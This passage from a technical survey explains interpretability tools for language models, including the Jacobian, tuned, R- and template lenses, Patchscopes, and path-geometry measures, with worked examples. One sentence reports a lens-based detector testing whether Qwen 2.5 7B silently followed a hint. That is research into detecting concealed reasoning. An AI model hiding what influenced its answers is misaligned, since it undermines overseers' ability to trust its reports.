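Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to describe the vector. We run the model on the sushi prompt and save the vector at "sushi" after some layer. We then run the model on a second prompt, such as "Paris: the capital of France. Einstein: a German physicist. x:", and replace the vector at "x" with the saved one. The remaining layers then run, and the model might continue with "a Japanese dish". If we insert the vector after the last layer instead, only normalization and unembedding remain, so the method reduces to the logit lens.

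A description can contain several words and can relate them to each other, which a ranked list cannot. But the layers that run after the insertion also do work of their own. If the saved vector encodes only "sushi", the second run can still add "Japanese" through ordinary subject enrichment, so the description does not show that Japan was present in the saved vector. Gurnee and colleagues also note that free-text methods cost more to run and may produce statements with no basis in the vector. (A later section uses Patchscopes to find out where in the model each of the two facts becomes available.)

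### Computing the Jacobian lens

The matrix of the Jacobian lens for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled from data similar to the model's training data. A text of 128 tokens contains 8,256 such pairs of positions, so the average covers about 8 million Jacobians.

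One backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the effects of all earlier vectors at once on the sum of one final-layer coordinate over all positions. Each coordinate needs its own pass, so a model of width 4,096 needs 4,096 backward passes per text. The result is one matrix per layer, and reading a vector then takes a single matrix multiplication.

This method differs from the maps of Hernandez and colleagues mainly in that it averages over general text instead of fixing a relation in advance. Strengthening "Japan" in the middle layer raises the score of "Tokyo" in a question about capitals and the score of "Japanese" in a question about languages. Each of these effects occurs in few contexts, so averaging makes it small, but the effect on the word "Japan" itself occurs in many contexts and remains.

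The lens is not very sensitive to how it is computed. With only 10 texts, it recovered hidden intermediate words better than the logit and tuned lenses. Holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass changed the results modestly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added meaningless words.

The comparison of the lenses used six sets of prompts that require a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One set consists of two-hop questions, and another of lines of poetry for which the model has to plan a rhyme. A word counted as recovered if it was among the lens's top k words in any layer, for various values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-hop questions and larger for foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, poetry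 and misspelled words.

The tuned lens did worst, and on two sets it recovered almost nothing. In those sets, the researchers read the vector at a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the hidden word.

One of the prompts asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments such as "vah" before layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" sometimes at a lower rank. (Layer numbers in this study run from 0 to 100 and give the percentage of the way through the model.)

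### Why a trained map skips ahead

The tuned lens learns which predictions usually go with a given vector. An invented example shows why this favors the answer over the intermediate step. Let x be 1 if a vector represents Japan and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the text asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. The later layers pass x directly to the score of "Japan". They also look up the capital by adding

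12 × max(0, x + r − 1.5)

to the score of "Tokyo". This is 6 if both x and r are 1, and zero otherwise. Suppose that Japan is present at 1 percent of positions, and that 20 percent of those positions belong to a question about capitals.

A regression compares the positions where Japan is present with the rest. Where Japan is present, the average score of "Tokyo" is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 higher and that of "Japan" is only 1 higher, so the regression ranks "Tokyo" first.

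The derivative of the "Tokyo" score with respect to x is 12 where the lookup is active and zero elsewhere. The lookup is active at only 0.2 percent of positions, so the average derivative is 0.024. The derivative of the "Japan" score is 1 everywhere, so the Jacobian lens ranks "Japan" first. It would rank "Tokyo" first if the lookup were active at more than one twelfth of positions, which could happen if the texts used for averaging contained enough questions about capitals.

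In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein. If the vectors have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the output is a function of the vector, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares regression. For example, the function x³ has the derivative 3x². If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If x is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but x³ equals x, so the regression slope is 1.

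In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that the vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian, because a few of their entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving the error that results from non-Gaussian distributions. They found that this error is largest in the early layers of Qwen3 8B.

A regression and a derivative would differ in another way even if all vectors were Gaussian, because the final vector at "is" also depends on the vectors at other positions. If another position usually encodes "Tokyo" whenever this one encodes "Japan", a regression attributes the effect of both to this vector, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed.

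The tuned lens also has an offset, which is the same for every input. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its matrix was almost the identity, and the offset accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the next token. The better predictions in those layers therefore give almost no information about the vector.

### Word vectors and sparse decompositions

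The Jacobian lens also assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the middle layer. Apart from normalization, the score of a word is u · (J_ℓ h), which equals (J_ℓᵀ u) · h. The vector

v = J_ℓᵀ u

is the word's lens vector. In the two-dimensional example, where the later layers swap the coordinates, the lens vector of "Japan" is (0, 1).

The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write h as a combination of lens vectors. The highest-scoring words are also repetitive, because related words such as "Japan" and "Japanese" have similar vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a small set of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, whose sum, with nonnegative weights, approximates h. The J-space is their name for the set of all vectors that equal such a sum exactly. They compare it to the consciously accessible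 part of human mental activity, but the lens does not depend on that comparison.

The limit of 25 comes from a test in which Gurnee and colleagues added lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle and later layers, this typically happened after about 25 vectors.

At that number, the lens vectors explained at most 10 percent more of the activation's variance than an equal number of random directions. In the first third of the model, almost no lens vectors passed the test. The lens vectors together span nearly all of the activation space, but a short list of words leaves most of a typical vector unexplained. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other low-level properties of the text.

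This small part has a large effect on what the model writes. To show this, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a sum of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped one item's vector for another's.

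| Vectors exchanged | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two items | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers scaled all these changes to the same size, so a difference in strength does not explain why the remainder failed. Part of the result follows from how lens vectors are defined, as the directions that most affect the model's choice of words. But that definition concerns small changes averaged over general text, while the experiment made large changes on specific prompts.

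### Exchanging one word for another

The exchange needs some care because lens vectors overlap. Suppose that the lens vectors of "Japan" and "Italy" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that the vector at "sushi" is h = (3.3, 0.4, 2). This h is the sum of 3 times the "Japan" vector, 0.5 times the "Italy" vector and (0, 0, 2). Its dot product with the "Italy" vector is 2.3, but 1.8 of that comes from the "Japan" component, so the dot product makes Italy seem more strongly present than it is.

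The pseudoinverse recovers the correct amounts. Let V be the matrix with the two lens vectors as columns. The coordinates of h are

c = V⁺h, where V⁺ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which gives c = (3, 0.5). The swap reverses the order of the two coordinates, giving c′ = (0.5, 3), and changes the vector to

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

Here h′ = (2.3, 2.4, 2). The third coordinate stays the same, as does everything else at right angles to both lens vectors. Researchers can strengthen the swap by scaling up the change. They usually apply the swap at every position and in a range of layers, so that later layers cannot easily restore "Japan".

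Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap works for different questions. They replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same for months, animals and numbers. The model gave the answer that fits the new word in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with a swap of double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap. (The next section covers swaps of the unstated intermediate in two-hop questions.)

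According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the logit and tuned lenses are mainly useful for reading, while the Jacobian lens's vectors are also useful for changing a model's behavior. The difference is one of degree, since every lens assigns a vector to each word. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the same swaps with all three lenses, those with the Jacobian lens changed the model's answer substantially more often. In two-hop questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden word also changed the model's predictions about twice as much as deleting either other lens's vector for that word.

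### Which directions the average favors

Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four open language models, the average of many Jacobians differs greatly from each of them. The usual justification for a Jacobian, that it describes small changes around one point, therefore does not explain what the average shows. Their theory instead identifies three properties that make a direction v prominent in the average.

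Let K be the Jacobian, in one context, from one position to another a given number of tokens later (the lag). The magnitude a is the average length of Kv. It is large if a change along v grows from layer to layer or continues to affect later tokens. The lag coherence compares the effects at different lags in the same context. If a change has the effect (1, 0) on the next token and (−1, 0) on the one after, the average is zero and so is the lag coherence. The context coherence compares effects in different contexts. Suppose a change always raises "Japan" by 1, but raises "Tokyo" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another. The two effects, (1, 3) and (1, −3), each have length 3.16, but their average, (1, 0), has length 1, so the context coherence is 1/3.16, or 0.32.

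The factors multiply to give the length of v after applying the average Jacobian:

‖Jv‖ = context coherence × lag coherence × a

The average therefore gives more weight to directions whose effects are strong and stay similar across tokens and texts. A document's topic fits this description better than the next word's part of speech, which changes constantly.

The formula contains no term for how much activations vary along v, which helps explain the small share of variance. Suppose activations vary along only two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second. If the average Jacobian maps the first direction to zero and amplifies the second, the lens depends only on a direction that accounts for 1 percent of the variance. If the two variances were swapped, the same lens would depend on a direction that accounts for 99 percent.

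Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that had to track three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the main directions of the average Jacobian followed the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast they moved around the ring, the order was correct in every run for one layer and in all but one run for the other. The results for context coherence were noisier. These are toy models, so the experiments do not show how well the theory ranks concepts in a large language model.

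The theory also suggests lenses that weight lags with a wave, instead of equally, to emphasize features that change at a chosen rate. In the toy models, this picked out the variables that changed at that rate.

The theory's formula counts a vector's effects only from the next token onward, so it omits the effect on the vector's own position. Yan and colleagues found that this effect is among the strongest, especially in late layers. They measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3 8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbor. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or depend on many earlier ones.

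They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position where a hidden word ranked in the top ten. The table shows averages per prompt.

| Pairs included | All six tasks | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Each position with itself | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Only different positions | 15.0 | 16.8 |

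Keeping the strongest 20 percent of pairs improved the average but not the result for two-hop questions. For those questions, effects on other positions were enough, while effects on the same position gave a worse result. This makes sense if the model writes "Japan" into a vector mainly for later positions to use. But the paper describes work in progress on one model, and the differences for two-hop questions are small.

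### Concepts without a single token

The Jacobian lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how the words relate, so it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has eight legs.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words that span several tokens. They had a model write short passages that a given word would naturally follow, without using the word itself. They averaged the vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all words, and multiplied by the inverse of the vectors' covariance matrix. By Stein's theorem, the result would approximately equal a lens vector if the vectors were Gaussian. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the template lens worked about equally well for hidden words of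 one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens did much worse as the words got longer.

However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer. This supports the explanation above, because both lenses depend on which words usually follow a vector rather than on the effect of changing it.

### Noisy early layers and the R-lens

In the first third of a model, the top words of the Jacobian lens are mostly meaningless. Either these layers contain little that could be put into words, or the lens fails to pick up what is there. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in an experiment that didn't rely on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the vector changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, where the lens also starts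 to show meaningful words, the vector stayed close to that of one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, supports the second explanation. It uses the same average as the Jacobian lens but changes the backward pass, because errors can build up as derivatives pass through many layers. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output.

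Ordinary derivatives often don't add up in this way. Suppose an MLP layer multiplies 2 by 3. The derivatives with respect to the two inputs are 3 and 2. Multiplying each derivative by its input and adding the results gives 12, twice the output of 6. The R-lens halves both derivatives, so the total is 6.

Normalization causes a different error. It discards a vector's length, so the derivative along the vector's own direction is zero, even though the output depends on the vector. The R-lens restores the missing contribution by treating the divisor as a constant.

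The third change holds fixed the factor by which the function SiLU multiplies its input z. This factor is between 0 and 1 and normally depends on z. At z = 2, the output is 1.76, but the derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by z gives a contribution of 2.18. With the factor fixed at 0.88, the contribution equals the output, 1.76. These changes take almost no compute. But the R-lens no longer averages the model's true derivatives, so its vectors don't measure the effect of a small change.

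The R-lens helped more in larger models. It was no better in the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. In all the other models tested, it placed hidden words in the top ten more often. The advantage was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

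For the sushi question, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" in layer 4 and the Jacobian lens in layer 20. Some words appeared only in early layers, where the Jacobian lens missed them. At "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

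If "Japan" appears in an early layer's readout, it could be an association with sushi that the model does not use, so researchers also ran ablations. On 30 two-hop questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate word from the vectors at the prompt's second-to-last token. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction in nearly every model. When they removed directions only in the first half of the layers, the exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models. The early layers of larger models therefore contain some usable information that the Jacobian lens misses, but much of what that lens can read may still form only in later layers.

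### False positives and a failed replication

Like the attribute lens, the other lenses always return some words, whether or not the vector encodes them. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some top words, and they have not measured how often this happens. Sensible words can also mislead. For example, "Japan" may rank high at "sushi" in a sentence that has nothing to do with countries. Researchers can check a word by comparing its rank with its rank in similar prompts that don't require it, or by deleting or swapping the word to see whether the answer changes.

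Little evidence exists on how reliable the lens is as a detector. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, a detector using the lens scored 0.746 at identifying whether the model had silently followed a hint. A detector using only word frequencies in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behavior, the lens stayed near chance, so it did not produce a false pattern.

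An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens was better at predicting the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. In early layers, the correct token typically ranked in the thousands with the Jacobian lens, but never below about 43rd with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens was better in 22 of 23 layers, and the two were practically tied in the other (rank 221 for the Jacobian lens, 220 for the logit lens).

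The original fit used only 30 texts, but using 150 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens.

The next-token result agrees with the Anthropic study, in which the Jacobian lens also predicted the next token less well than the logit lens in most layers of Sonnet 4.5. The poor results for later tokens are harder to explain, because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions. The logit lens is known to work unusually well in GPT-2, and these models have at most 355 million parameters, far fewer than the models in which the Jacobian lens has worked.

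The GPT-2 test also did not look for hidden intermediate words, and finding these is the main reason to use the Jacobian lens. Anthropic's invited commentaries, by Dehaene, Naccache and others, include one in which Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings. Nanda used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model about 75 times as large as GPT-2 medium, and needed only 25 texts to fit the lens.

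## Measuring the path of a representation through the layers

Researchers use a lens to read what a vector contains at one layer, and path measures to describe how the vector moves across layers, regardless of its content. To compute a path measure, they treat the vectors at successive layers as points, connect them in order, and measure the length and shape of the resulting path. If hard questions or wrong answers produced paths with a recognizable shape, researchers could detect them without choosing in advance which word or fact to look for.

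### Displacement, turning angle and dimension

Let h₀ be the starting embedding and h₁, …, h_L the vectors after each of L layers. The displacement of layer ℓ is whatever that layer adds to the residual stream, and the turning angle is the angle between two successive displacements:

v_ℓ = h_ℓ − h_ℓ₋₁

θ_ℓ = arccos(v_ℓ · v_ℓ₊₁ / (‖v_ℓ‖ ‖v_ℓ₊₁‖))

An angle of 0 degrees means two layers push the vector in the same direction, and 180 degrees means the second layer pushes it in the opposite direction from the first. The path length is the sum of the lengths of all displacements.

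For example, suppose a vector of width 2 starts at (1, 1), moves to (4, 5) after the first layer and to (9, 5) after the second. The displacements are (3, 4) and (5, 0). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 15, so the cosine of the turning angle is 15/25 = 0.6, and the angle is 0.93 radians, or 53 degrees. The path length is 10, and the straight line from start to end has length 8.94, so the length-to-chord ratio is 10/8.94 = 1.12. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and larger for a less direct one.

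Other measures compare many inputs at the same layer. Prompts about animals, for example, converge if their representations move closer together relative to those of other prompts. The convergence index is the average distance between members and non-members of a category, minus the average distance between members. If animal prompts are on average 0.5 from each other and 0.9 from vehicle prompts, the index is 0.4.

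The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because one angle locates every point on it. The participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses, counts directions of variation instead. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, it equals

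(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For points spread evenly around a circle, two directions have equal variance and the ratio is 2.

### Three small models and five kinds of prompt

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, applied such measures to GPT-2 small (12 layers), TinyLlama 1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers). They wrote 150 short prompts, 30 of each of five kinds: semantic categories, rewordings (such as "cat" and "a cat"), analogies, multi-step reasoning, and ambiguous words in two different contexts. When a prompt had several tokens, they averaged the token vectors at each layer, so the path describes the whole prompt.

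| Measure | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Same, with random categories | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean turning angle, reasoning (radians) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mean turning angle, rewordings (radians) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Growth in distance between senses of a word | 5.6× | 4.9× | 5.1× |
| Depth at which the senses begin to separate | 22% | 23% | 21% |

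Prompts from the same category converged in the middle and later layers. Paths turned most on reasoning prompts (0.71 to 0.83 radians), less on analogies (0.54 to 0.61) and least on rewordings. The paper's abstract gives the first range for reasoning and analogies together, but the detailed results give it for reasoning alone. Ranking the prompt types by path length gave the same order. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature could indicate how complex a task is, without any training or labels.

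The controls support some of these results better than others. Random categories brought the convergence index close to zero, so the real categories matter, although animal prompts might also share wording. In untrained copies of the models, the turning angles for different kinds of prompt differed by less than 0.05 radians, so the larger differences depend on training. Shuffling the order of the layers is a weaker control because the convergence index is computed separately for each layer, and shuffling only rearranges the same numbers.

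These controls don't rule out differences in length, vocabulary or grammar between reasoning prompts and rewordings. The researchers also took the representation of a single-word concept from one token but averaged over many tokens for longer prompts, so some of the differences between paths may come from the measurement method.

The result for ambiguous words needs replication most. The distance between the vectors for "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank" grew from 0.11 to 0.67 in GPT-2, while for unambiguous control words it grew by a factor of only 1.1. But the figure's caption gives a growth factor of 6.5 "in mock data", so it is unclear whether the plotted curves come from the models.

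### What random steps look like

If the layers' updates are unrelated to each other, we should expect a representation to follow a winding path. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. At width 4,096, the angle between them is typically within about one degree of 90. A path of random steps therefore turns by about 90 degrees at every layer, and its length-to-chord ratio is far above 1. For example, 12 mutually perpendicular steps of length 1 give a path length of 12 and a start-to-end distance of √12, so the ratio is √12, or about 3.46.

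In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) compared each word's real path with 1,000 random paths that had the same step lengths but random directions. They tested twelve models from the BERT family and its relatives, which read text in both directions. In the base version of BERT, 1,055 of 1,100 turning angles were between 80 and 100 degrees, close to what random directions would give. But the average length-to-chord ratio was 5.29, compared with 3.42 for the random paths, so later steps partly canceled earlier ones.

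Di Sipio and colleagues compare this to the curved spacetime of general relativity, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. BERT normalizes the vector after each addition, which keeps its length roughly constant and so limits how far it can get from its starting point, however many steps it takes. The random paths don't have this limit.

Their last experiment compares the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" with its path after they delete either "river" or "yesterday". Deleting "river" changed the path more. This design is better than comparing unrelated prompts because it checks whether any deletion would have the same effect. But deleting "river" also moves "bank" one position to the left, while deleting "yesterday" does not.

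The angles that Pandey and colleagues report, 15 to 48 degrees, are much smaller than those in BERT. Averaging over tokens may explain some of the gap, because it cancels updates that differ between tokens and keeps those they share. We can therefore compare turning angles across papers only if they were measured in the same way. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), for example, follows each word separately and leaves out the starting embedding, which Pandey and colleagues include.

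### Growing vectors and dominant dimensions

Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer. Suppose a vector moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (4, 0). Its path length is 3, but normalization makes all three vectors identical before each enters the next layer.

Normalizing the vectors first creates a different problem, because it can bend a straight path. The points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a straight line, so the turning angle is zero. Scaling them to length 1 puts them on a circle, and the angle between the two displacements becomes 0.55 radians, as large as the average angle for analogies in Pandey and colleagues' experiment. Neither version is wrong, but a result that appears in only one may reflect the coordinates more than the model. *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth* (Jung and Jung, 2026) follows changes in the scores of the vocabulary's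 words rather than in the raw vectors.

The same problem affects measures of convergence. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 texts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The distances between the final-token vectors of different texts grew from layer to layer, but their average cosine similarity hardly changed. Pandey and colleagues avoid this problem in their convergence index by scaling every vector to length 1.

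Adding up updates also makes the vectors at neighboring layers similar. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all previous ones, the cosine similarity between the vectors after layers ℓ and ℓ + 1 is √(ℓ/(ℓ + 1)). The similarity rises from 0.71 between layers 1 and 2 to 0.98 between layers 31 and 32, although every layer adds something entirely new. Pandey and colleagues interpret low similarity in the first quarter of the layers and higher similarity in the middle as two phases of computation. Addition alone would also produce a rise, but not the small drop they found near the end.

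*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines an effective depth that is 1 if all layers have the same representation and L if the L representations are unrelated. If the layers' updates are perpendicular and equal in size, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 however deep the model is. The paper uses this value as a baseline. Fifteen of sixteen models scored below it, mostly because their updates pointed in related directions. A score of 1.5 in a model with 32 layers therefore doesn't mean that the other layers do nothing.

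The sixteenth model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 18 percent above the baseline before the researchers corrected for unusually long vectors at the first token, and 27 to 42 percent below it afterward, depending on the correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector reached about 310 times the usual length. If the other nine vectors in a ten-token prompt have length 1, the first token contributes 31 to the length of the average vector, and the others together add at most 0.9. In a twenty-token prompt, the first token contributes 15.5. The first token can therefore determine most of an average over tokens, and the path length can depend on the number of tokens in the prompt.

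Gahtan and colleagues used three checks that would also suit studies of curvature: leaving out the first token, scaling every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, and removing the one or three directions with the most variance. The last check matters because a single direction can dominate a measure. For example, four directions with equal variance have a participation ratio of 4, but if one has a variance of 97 and the others 1 each, the ratio is 1.06. The ratio then barely reflects the three smaller directions, even if the model's answer depends on them.

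### Why estimates of intrinsic dimension rise

Many researchers report that intrinsic dimension rises in early layers and falls in later ones, and interpret the peak as the place where a model forms abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise, because a layer can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor, and no such map increases the dimension of a set. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary yields only separate points.

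The estimates rise because of how researchers calculate them. A common estimator uses the distances T₁ and T₂ from a point to its two nearest neighbors, and for a single point it equals 1 / log(T₂/T₁). With distances of 10 and 11, the estimate is 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to 20.5, even though the set of points may be no more complex. In the early layers of all three language models, distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts, so their ratios approached 1.

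The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly variance is spread across directions. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the familiar rise and fall is real but reflects this spread, not the number of coordinates. The participation ratio measures the spread directly.

### Classifying answers by their displacements

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) tested whether a representation's path through the layers can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It first tried simple measures, including step length, turning angle and total path length, on multiple-choice tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, step length worked best, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. The results were even less consistent in Qwen 2.5 14B. This counts against using curvature alone as a general indicator of reasoning.

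They then kept the directions of the displacements as well as their sizes. For each question, they appended one of the possible answers, ran the model, and recorded the displacement at every token and layer. An LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence step by step, learned to predict from these displacements whether the answer was correct. They trained it on one test and evaluated it on eight others. The table shows its average accuracy, in percent, on those eight tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

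| Training set | Probe on the middle layer | LSTM on displacements | LSTM on raw vectors | Displacements without their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The LSTM on displacements beat the linear probe for all eight training sets, including the three in the table. But the LSTM is a more powerful classifier and receives every token and layer, so its advantage may not come from using displacements. Comparing it with the LSTM on raw vectors is fairer, since only the input differs. Raw vectors did better after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA. The last column shows a network that processes each displacement separately and averages the results. It did worse than the LSTM on displacements for all three training sets,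 which suggests that the order of the steps carries information, although the two networks also differ in design.

Damirchi and colleagues use displacements to remove information about particular words, because that information might help a classifier for the wrong reasons. Subtracting one layer's vector from the next removes whatever stays constant between them. But the displacements add up to the final vector minus the starting embedding, so an LSTM can recover much of what the raw vectors contain. In tests for toxic language, displacements transferred to a new dataset better than raw vectors did in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and worse in the fourth.

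With solved examples in the prompt, the model itself averaged 75.7 percent accuracy across the nine tests. The trajectory classifier exceeded this average when trained on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA, but not when trained on any of the other five sets. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 96.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1 percent. The higher score is hard to explain, but a cue unrelated to reasoning may have helped, such as a difference in how the model represents right and wrong options.

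The tests also measure whether the classifier picks the correct option, not whether an argument is valid, so it may be detecting which statements fit the model's knowledge. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Damirchi and colleagues replaced the abstract's claim that the method finds "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning with the claim that it captures "structural patterns". *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, in which the model processes the same question once with a correct one-token answer and once with an incorrect one. This keeps the length the same, though the answer words still differ.

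### An exact linear map for one prompt

The displacements show what each layer added, but not how the input words produced it. Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, writes the entire computation for one prompt as a sum of matrix products:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

Here x₁ to x_k are the starting embeddings of the k tokens, and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden obtains the matrices by running the model once and then calculating derivatives while holding fixed the attention weights, the divisors used in normalization, and the factors by which the MLP layers scale their inputs. (The R-lens holds the last two fixed for a similar reason.) In models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close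 to the limit of the computer's precision.

The function f(x, y) = (x², xy), which sends (3, 1) to (9, 3), shows why this works and why more than one matrix can give the exact output. If we read x² as x times x and xy as x times y, and fix the first factor of each at 3, we get the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), which maps (3, 1) exactly to (9, 3). If we instead fix y at 1 in the second product, we get the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), which also give (9, 3). The first matrix attributes the output 3 to y, while the other attributes it to x. Golden's matrices likewise depend on which factors the method fixes.

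The matrices also don't describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. If x rises from 3 to 3.1, the first output rises to 9.61. The fixed matrix gives 9.3, while the ordinary Jacobian, with its offset, gives 9.6.

Golden's maps also differ from linear relational embeddings in that each applies to only one prompt, while a linear relational embedding has to work for many subjects. Golden computes separate sets of matrices for "The capital of Japan is" and "The capital of Peru is", after the model has processed each prompt. We therefore can't learn anything about Peru from an exact result for Japan. The capital map of Hernandez and colleagues is much less precise, with a faithfulness of 0.88, but it was tested on new countries, so it provides evidence about the relation.

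It is easy to find a matrix that is exact for a single input, since yxᵀ/(x · x) maps any nonzero vector x to any chosen vector y. Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights, so we can learn something about the computation from their structure. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular vectors accounted for most of the map in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of the input vectors corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some of the output vectors to possible continuations such as "most" and "first". If the matrices for many countries were nearly the same, that would be evidence for a single map from countries to capitals.

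### Curvature and the work of reasoning

Lengths and turning angles alone aren't enough to determine whether an answer is right. If we rotated every vector on a path so that the direction for "Tokyo" became the direction for "Rome", the lengths and angles would stay the same, so a path to the wrong capital can have the same shape as a path to the right one. The LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues can distinguish such paths because its input also includes the directions.

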